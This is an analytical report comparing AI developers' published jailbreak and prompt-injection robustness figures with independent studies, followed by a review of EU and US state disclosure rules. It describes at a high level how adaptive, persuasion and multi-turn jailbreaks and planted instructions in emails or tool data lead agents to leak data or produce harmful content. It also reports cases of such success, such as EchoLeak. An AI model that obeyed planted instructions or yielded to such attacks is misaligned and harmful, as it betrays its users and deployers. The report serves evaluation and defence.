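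These results support OpenAI's and Anthropic's general claims about resistance to known jailbreaks. They don't show that either company's models improved between generations, because Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks. Google's claim that Gemini 3 resists attacks better than earlier models could still be true, since FAR.AI tested no earlier Gemini models. A developer that compares its model only with its own previous ones can report steady progress while remaining far behind its competitors.

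### Attackers that respond to refusals

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, covers the adaptive attacks that FAR.AI left out. Franco first tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 and later added Fable 5.1. An attacking model worked through 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud to child safety. Five judge models from different companies then reviewed every apparent success, and at least four had to agree that the answer was harmful.

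The table gives the attack success rate per attempt. In the tree search, the attacker tries several rewordings of a request and develops the promising ones. The whole search counts as one attempt. In the persuasion attack, the attacker rewords the request once and gets no feedback. The static disguises are fixed templates.

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
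| Adaptive tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

Static disguises almost never worked, despite nearly 47,000 attempts on each of the two models tested with them. The tree search succeeded against Fable 5 on one request in 20, so testing with static disguises alone would make the model seem almost unbreakable when it isn't. FAR.AI's variants were more elaborate than these disguises, so its zero success rate against Fable 5 is stronger evidence of robustness, but it doesn't show how well the model resists an attacker that adapts to refusals.

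FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but Franco's judges confirmed 426 harmful answers from the model under tree search and persuasion attacks. These findings are compatible because Franco counted individual answers, while FAR.AI looked for methods that work on most requests in a domain. Franco's categories also include much milder material, such as misinformation and insults. In cybersecurity, which both studies covered, the two attacks succeeded against Fable 5 only 0.28% of the time.

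Most surprisingly, attacks succeeded three times as often against the newest model, Fable 5.1, as against Fable 5, and one-shot persuasion succeeded 18 times as often.

However, Franco changed the attacking model between the two rounds, so the later attacker may have been better. He argues that a stronger attacker would have raised success rates in all the tests, whereas tree search on child-safety requests succeeded about half as often against Fable 5.1 (5.5%) as against Fable 5 (10.2%). The argument is decent but not decisive, because the new attacker could be better at persuasion in particular. Franco has not run the new attacker against Fable 5, which would settle the question.

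Anthropic itself acknowledges that the model behind Fable 5.1 handles single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models, and Franco reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It is therefore fairly certain that there was a decline, but the threefold and eighteenfold figures remain uncertain.

Some of Fable 5's advantage comes from how often it gave no answer. It returned text in 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among answered attempts, the tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5, 10.1% against Opus 4.8 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Franco infers that the three models are about equally easy to break when they answer. But each model answered a different set of prompts, and Fable 5 may have answered mainly the milder ones. For a deployer, no answer is a good response to a request for malware but a problem when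 the request is legitimate. The study contains only harmful requests, so it doesn't show how often the models leave legitimate ones unanswered.

The results also depend on the choice of judges. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0% of the suspected jailbreaks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5%. Fable 5 ranks as the most robust model however many judges must agree, but Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 swap places if one or two votes are enough. In about a fifth of the confirmed cases, the answer opened with a refusal or an educational framing but then supplied the material, for example by listing manipulation tactics as things to recognise. Franco is probably right to count most of these as failures, but some readers would consider such a list ordinary advice for potential victims. This uncertainty is greatest for psychological manipulation, where the rate against Fable 5.1 was 45.6%,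 the highest for any subcategory.

### Single messages and conversations

Cisco tested whether attacks work better when spread over a conversation. According to SC Media, it sent 30,090 single-turn prompts to 15 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, and held 1,456 multi-turn conversations with them. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations.

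Cisco calls these attacks prompt injections, but many are closer to jailbreaks, because a user tries to talk the model into producing hate speech or other forbidden content. Cisco also sells products that screen and monitor AI use, so it has a commercial interest in the study's conclusion that deployers need such protections outside the model. This interest doesn't justify dismissing the measurements, but it is a reason to look for simpler explanations of them.

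One simple explanation is that a conversation gives the attacker more chances. Cisco's conversations contained 6,986 prompts, or about 4.8 each. The formula for repeated attempts, $1-(1-p)^k$, shows what would happen if each message were an independent attempt with the single-turn success rate:

| Model | Single-turn rate | Predicted from 4.8 independent attempts | Multi-turn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
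| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 12% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 62% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 86% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 99% | 30.9% |

For Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast, extra attempts alone could explain almost all of the increase. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, attacks spread over a conversation succeeded more often than the formula predicts, which suggests that gradual persuasion helped. The calculation is rough, because the average conversation length may differ between models and repeated attempts usually succeed less often than the formula implies.

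Nova Micro doesn't fit at all. A model that complies with most single prompts should rarely resist five of them, so the conversations probably contained different or milder requests. If so, the gap between a model's single-prompt and conversation rates doesn't measure the effect of conversation alone.

The change in rankings is more certain. Gemini 3 Pro resisted single prompts much better than Nova Micro but was far more vulnerable in conversation, and differences that large are not due to chance. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 also swapped ranks, but their multi-turn rates are too close to separate reliably with an average of only 97 conversations per model. Settings also mattered, as switching on reasoning cut Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate from 88.3% to 43.5%.

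Cisco criticises model cards for relying on single-turn results. That was fair of many cards in early 2026, but OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra includes a multi-turn jailbreak test with held-out attackers. A deployer that runs a customer chatbot should give that test more weight than a single-turn score, because its users can send more than one message.

### How much an attack adds

A model that gives an unsafe answer under attack might have given the same answer to a plain request. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that develops AI benchmarks, checks for this by putting each request to the model unchanged and then altered with known single-turn jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) used 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards such as violent crime and privacy. The same graders and rules applied to both sets of answers.

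The difference is what they call the resilience gap:

$$\text{Resilience gap} = \text{NVR}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

The non-violating response rate (NVR) is the share of answers that break none of the benchmark's safety rules. Across eight open-weight models, NVR fell 7.57 percentage points, from 88.92% on plain requests to 81.35% under jailbreaks, as unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The baseline is needed to interpret the 18.65% because the models gave unsafe answers to plain requests more than half as often as to jailbreaks.

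The gap differed sharply by model size. The three smaller models, with at most 31 billion parameters, had a mean gap of about 21 points. If the overall average weights every model equally, the five larger models must have averaged slightly below zero, and three of them gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may be robust, may have failed to understand the altered requests, or may have refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. The graders tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, and their mistakes could also have contributed.

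A model that refuses whenever it recognises the style of a jailbreak would score very well on the resilience gap, but it might also refuse a harmless request in the same format. Maple and colleagues therefore recommend reading safety and resilience scores alongside measures of capability.

The benchmark covers only open-weight models, so it does not test any claim about Claude, GPT or Gemini. The most useful part for deployers is the paired design, which they can copy with requests from their own work. Staff from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the co-authors, so it is less independent of the industry than FAR.AI's leaderboard. MLCommons keeps the attack prompts private, partly to stop developers from fitting their models to the test.

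### Agents and planted instructions

Resistance to jailbreaks is weak evidence of resistance to indirect injections. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, but a third of the attacks on Sol succeeded in *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of attacks on agents doing office work. PromptArmor, the security company behind the benchmark, took tasks from GDPval, a set of realistic professional assignments, and added attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found. Successful attacks led to outcomes such as stolen data or ransomware.

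The same benchmark includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, so it is a useful check on the figures in the two developers' cards. PromptArmor labels its results k=5 and ran every model at medium effort.

| Model | Gray Swan's attacks within 15 attempts, as developers reported | PromptArmor's attacks, with margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% (Anthropic); 27.0% (OpenAI) | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
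| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% (Anthropic) | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% (OpenAI) | 7.6% ± 3.8 |

PromptArmor's benchmark supports OpenAI's claim that Astra is much more robust than Sol. The attack success rate fell about fourfold from Sol to Astra, which is close to the improvement on Gray Swan's attacks but far short of the eighteenfold improvement OpenAI measured with GPT-Red.

Opus 5 also did much better than Sol, as Anthropic reported, but by a factor of about three rather than ten. The benchmark does not support the earlier inference that Opus 5 is more robust than Astra, because their results are too close to tell apart. Google's newer models did best, with 4.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Argon's strong result agrees with Gray Swan's own tracker, where it came first.

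Like Cisco, PromptArmor has a commercial interest in alarming results, which help sell security products, and it advertises high success rates as a strength of the benchmark. The absolute rates may therefore be higher than in an ordinary deployment. The comparison between models is more credible because the tasks were the same for every model.

Anthropic commissioned an outside test of its coding agent, Claude Code, and reported the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each and kept them hidden from Anthropic. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with a comparable review mode and 19.03% without it.

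The clean result is weaker evidence for auto mode than it appears, because even with auto mode's protections off, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about once in 1,100 attempts. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7, not the models in the results. In Anthropic's own browser test, 3.70% of attempts succeeded against an unprotected Opus 5, about 40 times the rate in the outside test, so the outside test was probably easier to withstand.

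By the same calculation as for the 129 browser environments, finding no successful attacks in 72 scenarios is consistent with a true success rate of up to 4.1% in similar scenarios. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who publishes as wunderwuzzi (2026), reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that a targeted attack succeeded in 60–80% of a small sample of attempts. Anthropic told him that the product was working as designed, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Both results can be correct, because Trajectory Labs measured how often a prepared collection of attacks worked, while a determined attacker needs only one method that works and can then reuse it.

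Other tests in Anthropic's post show that auto mode makes mistakes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions to see which ones auto mode's classifier would miss. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. This is good evidence that the classifier improved, and the remaining 7% is a more useful warning to deployers than the headline figure of zero.

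A weakness in the product around a model can matter as much as one in the model. In June 2025 Aim Security, a security company, disclosed EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an organisation's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email that later led Copilot to leak internal data, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. The danger came from combining outside email, private files and a way to send data out, which a developer's test of the model alone would probably not have included.

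Incidents show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Timm and colleagues cite cases in which lone attackers, a terrorist group and state-backed hackers used AI models. Nobody knows how many other people tried the same thing and were refused, so these cases cannot confirm or refute a published attack success rate.

### Which claims held up

| Developer's claim | Outside evidence | Outcome |
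|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic: recent models resist known jailbreaks | No universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 in FAR.AI's test | Confirmed for static attacks in high-risk domains |
| Anthropic: the model behind Fable 5.1 handles single harmful requests somewhat worse | One-shot persuasion worked far more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5 in Franco's study | Direction confirmed, size uncertain |
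| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra resists indirect injection much better than GPT-5.6 Sol | PromptArmor's rate fell from 33.3% to 7.6% | Confirmed, but narrowed from an eighteenfold to about a fourfold improvement |
| Anthropic: no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in Claude Code's auto mode | A targeted attack succeeded in most of a small sample | Narrowed to the attacks in the commissioned test |
| Google: Gemini 3 is more resistant than earlier Gemini models | No outside comparison with an earlier Gemini in these tests | Unconfirmed |

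Some respected outside evaluations measure a model's capabilities rather than its robustness. Timm and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 evaluations of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, which tested the models' cybersecurity skills. A strong result means a successful jailbreak could do more harm, but it does not show how hard the model is to jailbreak.

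## Why developers disclose different amounts

In spring 2026, Anthropic published prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.8 on four surfaces, while Google published no injection rate for Gemini 3. The law does little to narrow such gaps. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to document risks and tests, but most of the detail goes to regulators or auditors. Neither the EU nor California requires developers to publish an attack success rate, and the New York and Illinois laws closely follow California's.

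### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, a category much like the foundation models in the Transparency Index. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the official text as at 27 July 2026, developers must document how they trained and tested a model and what their evaluations found. Annex XI lists the minimum contents. National authorities and the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, can request this documentation but must keep it confidential. The only document Article 53 requires developers to publish is a summary of the content used for training.

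Stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk, the risk that the most capable models could do serious damage across the EU market. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (individual calculations). The main duties, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, have applied since 2 August 2025 and include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". This testing can be internal or done by independent outsiders, according to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. The extra documentation for these models, covered in a separate section of Annex XI, also goes to regulators.

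Companies that build on a model get a different set of information. The minimum list, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII* page, includes the model's intended tasks, architecture, licence and the origin of its training and testing data, but not the results of adversarial tests. Article 53 also entitles these companies to enough information for a good understanding of the model's limitations, and a company could reasonably argue that weakness against planted instructions is one of them.

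The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the Act, makes such a request practical. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), an unofficial copy, commits developers to answering necessary requests within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. Developers can still protect trade secrets, and the code only encourages them to consider publishing the information. Only companies that integrate the model into an AI system have this right. A hospital that builds its own correspondence agent could ask the model's developer, but one that subscribes to a finished assistant would have to ask the assistant's supplier.

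### The EU's confidential model reports

The code's fullest document on robustness is the Model Report, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. A developer that follows the code normally gives this report to the AI Office by the time it releases a model with systemic risk. The only redactions allowed are those that national security law requires. The report must contain:

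- all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with an account of how the developer ran and scored the tests;
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- a high-level description of the training method and data;
- the safety measures, including how they hold up against jailbreaks, and their limitations.

One limitation the code gives as an example is directly relevant to adversarial training: training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later instances of it harder to identify. The AI Office could therefore learn about side effects of training that no system card mentions.

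The public gets much less. A developer publishes a summary of the report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary can describe the results at a high level and leave out anything that would weaken the developer's safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A regulator may therefore know a model's attack success rate while the companies building on that model do not.

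Even the AI Office may learn little about everyday prompt injection. The code specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. An injection that makes an agent pay a false invoice doesn't obviously fall under any of them. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to privacy and economic security, so an attack that worked on agents across Europe might count as one.

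### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a transparency report when they release a model, and a system card can serve as that report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), another unofficial copy, does not list an attack success rate among the required contents.

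The law also defines a catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A developer might report tests of jailbreaks for biological weapons to meet the law's reporting duty, but most prompt injections would fall far below the threshold. The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements also covers only catastrophic risk, so it gives deployers little protection against exaggerated claims about prompt injection.

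Developers can redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger cybersecurity or public safety. They must generally say what kind of information they removed and why.

New York amended its RAISE Act to match California's law more closely, and enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Companies that only use or build on other developers' models do not count as frontier developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats part of California's statement of intent word for word. Because the two laws match so closely, New York is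 unlikely to require developers to publish an attack success rate.

Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring independent safety audits of frontier models. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to mandate such audits. It otherwise closely follows the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

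The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The governor signed a later version, so some details may have changed. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. It may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on the results. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which need not involve attacking the model, and the bill does not require an attack success rate.

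| Document | Who can see the full version | What the public sees | Published attack success rate required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation, Annex XI | AI Office and national authorities, on request | No publication required | No |
| EU information for companies that build on a model, Annex XII | Those companies | No publication required | No |
| EU Model Report, under the voluntary code | AI Office | A summary, where necessary for systemic risk | No |
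| California transparency report | The developer, which must keep redacted material for five years | The report, with any redactions | No |
| New York transparency report, enforced from January 2027 | Not checked | The report | Unlikely |
| Illinois audit report, from 2028 | The auditor and the developer | A summary and a redacted copy | Not in the engrossed bill |

Incident reports also stay largely out of public view. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and the Illinois bill gives them 72 hours. Both exempt these reports from public-records laws. Both also provide for annual reports, but these include only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, so a deployer could not use them to find out which model had failed.

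### Secrecy about attacks and training

The law mostly lets developers decide whether to publish robustness figures, so their motives matter. Developers seldom explain their omissions, so most accounts of those motives are inferences.

OpenAI says it keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that the malicious abilities it trained into the program stay "out of the hands of adversarial actors". This security reason is convincing because GPT-Red could break nearly every model it was tested against, up to and including GPT-5.5. The same reasoning would justify withholding attacks that still work.

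The risk of helping attackers doesn't explain why Google published no injection rate for Gemini 3, since a percentage doesn't show anyone how to carry out an attack. OpenAI explained fake chain-of-thought attacks and published an example despite that risk. GPT-5.6 resists most of these attacks, but anyone still running GPT-5.1 is exposed to them.

Developers may also withhold details of their training methods to keep them from competitors, and both EU and California law let them protect trade secrets. This would explain why OpenAI credited Astra's resistance to jailbreaks to new training techniques without describing them, and why Anthropic documents its tests in far more detail than its training. But these explanations are guesses, and OpenAI's technical paper on GPT-Red is a clear counterexample. A competitor could learn from it how to reward the attacker, why to train many defenders and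 how to stop attackers from exploiting the graders.

OpenAI may have judged that its method would be of limited use to others without its computing power, training environments and GPT-Red itself. Secrecy may also protect a method less than it seems to, because researchers change employers. Two researchers, for example, co-wrote both Google's 2025 paper on defending Gemini and OpenAI's paper on GPT-Red. The wish to keep methods secret can explain why developers describe their training thinly, but not why they omit test results, which reveal very little about how they trained the model.

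### Reputation and Anthropic's bad results

A high attack success rate is bad publicity, so developers have a reason to publish only good results. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 reports a 31.5% attack success rate in the browser and a decline in coding, which is strong evidence that not all developers withhold bad results.

A sceptic could reply that the 31.5% was safe to publish because it appeared beside a rate of 0.5% with safeguards, which made the safeguards look good. The 31.5% was also an improvement on the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a rate of 50.7% on the same measure, according to VentureBeat.

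This reply works for the browser results but not for some of the others. In coding, safeguards only reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09% per attempt. On the desktop, persistent attackers still succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 with safeguards in more than half of cases. The browser figures also didn't keep improving. Without safeguards, Anthropic reported a rate of 5.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in May and 29.7% for Claude Mythos 5 in July.

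Anthropic therefore publishes unfavourable results, including some that remain unfavourable even with its safeguards in place. Reputation may still influence its decisions, because openness can earn good publicity. VentureBeat wrote that the 31.5% looked like a liability but was "the one solid piece of ground" in its comparison. A company that markets itself on safety could reasonably expect such coverage, though Anthropic has not given this as its reason for publishing.

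Reputation seems to affect how prominently developers present bad news more than whether they publish it. OpenAI published GPT-5.5's lower connectors score without calling it a regression, and Anthropic's launch post for Claude Opus 5.5 was more positive about injection than the model's card. Google claimed without giving figures that Gemini 3 had improved, which could reflect a concern for reputation, but could equally mean that Google had no injection test it considered good enough to publish.

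### How a good technical reason can hide a decline

OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that its latest models had saturated commonly used robustness tests. Two months later it dropped its connectors test and another old injection test from the Astra card for that reason, which was a sound technical decision.

It still broke a useful series of scores, because the Astra card has no connectors score to compare with GPT-5.5's, which was lower than its predecessor's. In July, OpenAI also claimed that each successive GPT release had become more robust. GPT-Red's falling success rate supports this claim, but the connectors scores contradict it for GPT-5.5. A reader who starts with the Astra card would not see this exception to the steady improvement.

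OpenAI probably didn't drop the test to hide that decline, since it had published the lower score in April. Whatever the motive, readers can't compare Astra with earlier models on that test. Statisticians who replace an old price index often publish the old and new versions side by side for a while so users can connect them. OpenAI did half of this by giving results for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on the newer GPT-Red test. To do the other half, it would have needed to run Astra on the connectors test too.

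### Cost, common measures and products

Good testing takes a lot of time and resources. OpenAI describes human red-teaming as time-intensive and hard to scale. The EU's code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, and outside evaluators also need access to the model, computing power and engineering support. Under the code, smaller developers can give less detail in their Model Reports and ask the AI Office for help with external testing. Any developer can go without external evaluators if it starts looking early and can't find qualified ones.

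Cost is at best a partial explanation for differences in disclosure. It might help explain why Mistral, which is much smaller than Google or Meta, was among the lowest scorers in the Transparency Index. But AI21 Labs is also small, and it rose from second-to-last in 2023 to first in 2025 among the six companies scored in every edition, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). These scores cover much more than robustness, so they are only indirect evidence about robustness disclosure. Meta, one of the most valuable companies in the world, released no technical report for Llama 4. Cost is also a poor explanation for withholding the results of tests a developer has already run, because publishing them costs almost nothing.

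Developers report different things partly because they lack a common measure. Article 55 requires developers to use "standardised protocols and tools", but VentureBeat found no industry standard for measuring injection. VentureBeat's explanation for why each developer built its own test is weak. It relies on a comment from Carter Rees, a vice-president at the company Reputation, that injections have nothing in common with known malware signatures, the patterns that security software looks for. The lack of a signature makes attacks hard to detect but doesn't prevent developers from sharing a set of test attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Gray Swan's benchmark, although they reported different results for the same model.

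The lack of a standard can explain why OpenAI published a score for connectors and Anthropic published a rate for browsers, but not why a developer would publish nothing. Anthropic reported results for four surfaces without an agreed method.

Developers also test the products they offer. Anthropic's browser test helps it improve its browser extension and gives customers a figure that applies to that product. Meta published results for the guardrail programs it offered alongside its Llama models. OpenAI fits this pattern less well. It already sold Codex, its coding agent, when it released GPT-5.5, but the injection results in that model's card covered only connectors.

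### Open weights

A developer that releases a model's weights can't prevent users from running the model without its safeguards or training it further until it stops refusing harmful requests. A low attack success rate measured with safeguards on would be weak evidence about the versions that criminals use, so the developer has less reason to publish that rate. The EU's code accounts for this by judging safety measures in light of how a developer releases its model, and by including attacks that retrain the model.

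This explanation applies mainly to jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim and does not want to remove the safeguards. A company that runs an open model on its own servers would benefit from a published injection rate just as much as a customer of Anthropic would. Developers of open models can also test the model alone, without safeguards, as MLCommons did for jailbreaks with eight open-weight models.

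Openness doesn't reliably predict disclosure either. Stanford HAI found that developers of open models were more transparent on average than developers of closed ones. IBM and AI21 Labs did very well, but three of the most influential open developers, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, disclosed little. EU law may contribute to these differences. Article 53 exempts models under a free and open-source licence from its documentation duties if the developer also publishes the weights, architecture and usage information. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so developers of the most capable open models must still meet those duties.

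### Company choices or shared incentives

More generally, Stanford HAI says that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, "rather than industry-wide incentives". Of the six companies the index has scored every year, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025. This reversal supports Stanford HAI's explanation, because an incentive that affected every company equally wouldn't produce it.

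Companies facing the same incentive can choose different levels of transparency because they have different amounts to lose. A developer with a low rate of successful prompt injections has much more to gain from publishing it than one with a high rate. The revised scoring in 2025 may also have moved some companies up or down.

There are too few companies to separate these causes. VentureBeat compared four developers, and at least seven explanations could account for the differences among them. Google's silence about Gemini 3's injection rate could reflect concern for its reputation, the lack of a standard measure, or a decision to put its effort elsewhere. Nothing Google has published rules out a combination of all three.

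A change in the rules for only some developers would be a better test. The engrossed Illinois bill requires audits only of developers with revenue above $500 million. Once audits begin in 2028, researchers could check whether developers above that threshold start to publish more than those below it. But only a few companies may be close enough to the threshold for a fair comparison.

### What attackers and deployers gain from a published rate

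The main argument for publishing more is that outsiders can check specific claims. PromptArmor's benchmark, for example, supported OpenAI's claim that Astra was more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, but showed a much smaller gap than OpenAI's figures suggested. Google's claim about Gemini 3 remains unconfirmed partly because it included no number to compare with the results of a later test. Published rates also let deployers compare a developer's models and see when a new one is worse.

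The main argument against disclosing more is that attackers read system cards too. They can use a table of results by surface to choose which agents to target. A description of the scenarios in which a model failed would help them more, and the text of a successful attack would help them most. Attacks often work on several models. Gray Swan selected attacks for its benchmark partly for this reason, so publishing them could endanger products from many companies.

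For a rate alone, though, the benefit to deployers is probably much larger than the benefit to attackers. Take the 3.70% of browser attempts that succeeded against Claude Opus 5 without safeguards. If every attempt had this chance of success, an attacker would need an average of $1/0.037$, or about 27, attempts to find one that worked. A deployer that wanted to measure the rate to within one percentage point, at 95% confidence, would need far more:

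$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.037\times 0.963}{0.01^2}\approx 1{,}370$$

Here $n$ is the number of independent attempts, and 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. Both figures are rough because real attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed, and an attacker might never succeed in one of the more resistant environments. But an attacker needs only one success, while a deployer needs a good estimate across many situations. Withholding the rate therefore protects the attacker's target very little and makes the deployer repeat a large test.

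Even if no criminal reads the published attacks, developers could train on them and raise their test scores without making their models more robust in general. This could happen unintentionally, because public attacks easily get into training data. GPT-5.6 did worse on held-out attacks, which may show how much familiarity matters, although OpenAI had chosen some of those attacks for their strength.

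However, keeping attacks private makes results harder to verify. Simula's reviewers objected that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. When a developer controls the attacks, the grading and the publication, readers have to trust it a great deal.

### Disclosing some of the detail

Developers can publish full results without publishing the attacks. Full results include the number of scenarios and attempts, the state of the safeguards, and the number of successes in each scenario. Anthropic's desktop results for Opus 5 came close to this. Readers could see that all the successful attacks occurred in a single scenario, but they couldn't copy the attacks. MLCommons likewise publishes scores and keeps its prompts private.

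Developers could also release attacks after a delay. Saturated tests would suit this, because their attacks rarely work on the developer's current models. OpenAI could publish its retired connectors test, and outsiders could run it on Astra. But people still use older models, sometimes without realising it. For example, Anthropic's safeguards reroute most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8. A developer would need to test the attacks on its older models, and preferably on other companies' models, before releasing them.

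The delay doesn't always need to be long. OpenAI disclosed GPT-Red's successful attack on the vending machine while new safeguards were still being tested. It described what the attack achieved, which was enough to warn operators of similar agents.

A developer can also let an outside group hold the test. Trajectory Labs kept its 72 injection scenarios hidden from Anthropic, so Anthropic couldn't tune its models to them. But Anthropic commissioned the work and published the results, which limits the evaluation's independence. The EU's code defines an independent evaluator more strictly, as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. It also protects evaluators' control over publishing their findings, which makes it harder for a developer to hide a bad result.

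Developers can give auditors and regulators details that would be dangerous to publish. The Illinois bill lets developers require auditors to read sensitive material on site and bar them from taking copies. An auditor could use this access to check that the tests described in a system card took place and that the developer reported them accurately, then publish its conclusion without revealing the attacks. The bill doesn't specifically require this check, so its value for robustness will depend on how auditors interpret their task.

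Regulators also need enough skilled staff to use what they receive. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that its existing staff constantly faced urgent deadlines. They had assumed the strictest rules would cover only about 5 to 15 developers. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years, which would give the AI Office many more unredacted reports to read.

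## How deployers can use disclosures to choose a model

There seems to be no study of whether deployers use published attack success rates when choosing a model. Broader research on how organisations buy AI, which covers security checks and supplier documents, suggests that many buyers receive little evidence about a system's performance and struggle to interpret what they receive.

### What buyers do now

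In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of the organisations surveyed had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. This 64% is made up of 40% that reviewed their tools periodically and 24% that did so once. About a third had no process. The 804 respondents came from 92 countries, according to AB magazine's *companies strengthen cyber defences*. The question covered only whether a process existed, so the 64% could include both organisations that spent a week red-teaming and organisations that only skimmed the supplier's privacy terms.

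In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the AI FactSheet, a list of 23 questions that US state and local governments ask companies selling them AI. They interviewed 19 suppliers and public employees and read 39 completed FactSheets. In 21 of the 39, the supplier gave no performance results, though 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. No supplier reported results on a public dataset.

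A FactSheet is much shorter than a system card and usually comes from a company that builds on someone else's model. Some suppliers told the researchers they couldn't answer questions about the underlying model because its developer hadn't given them the information. Agencies often relied instead on certifications such as SOC 2 and ISO. These cover an organisation's general practices, so they are little help in predicting whether an agent will obey an instruction hidden in an email.

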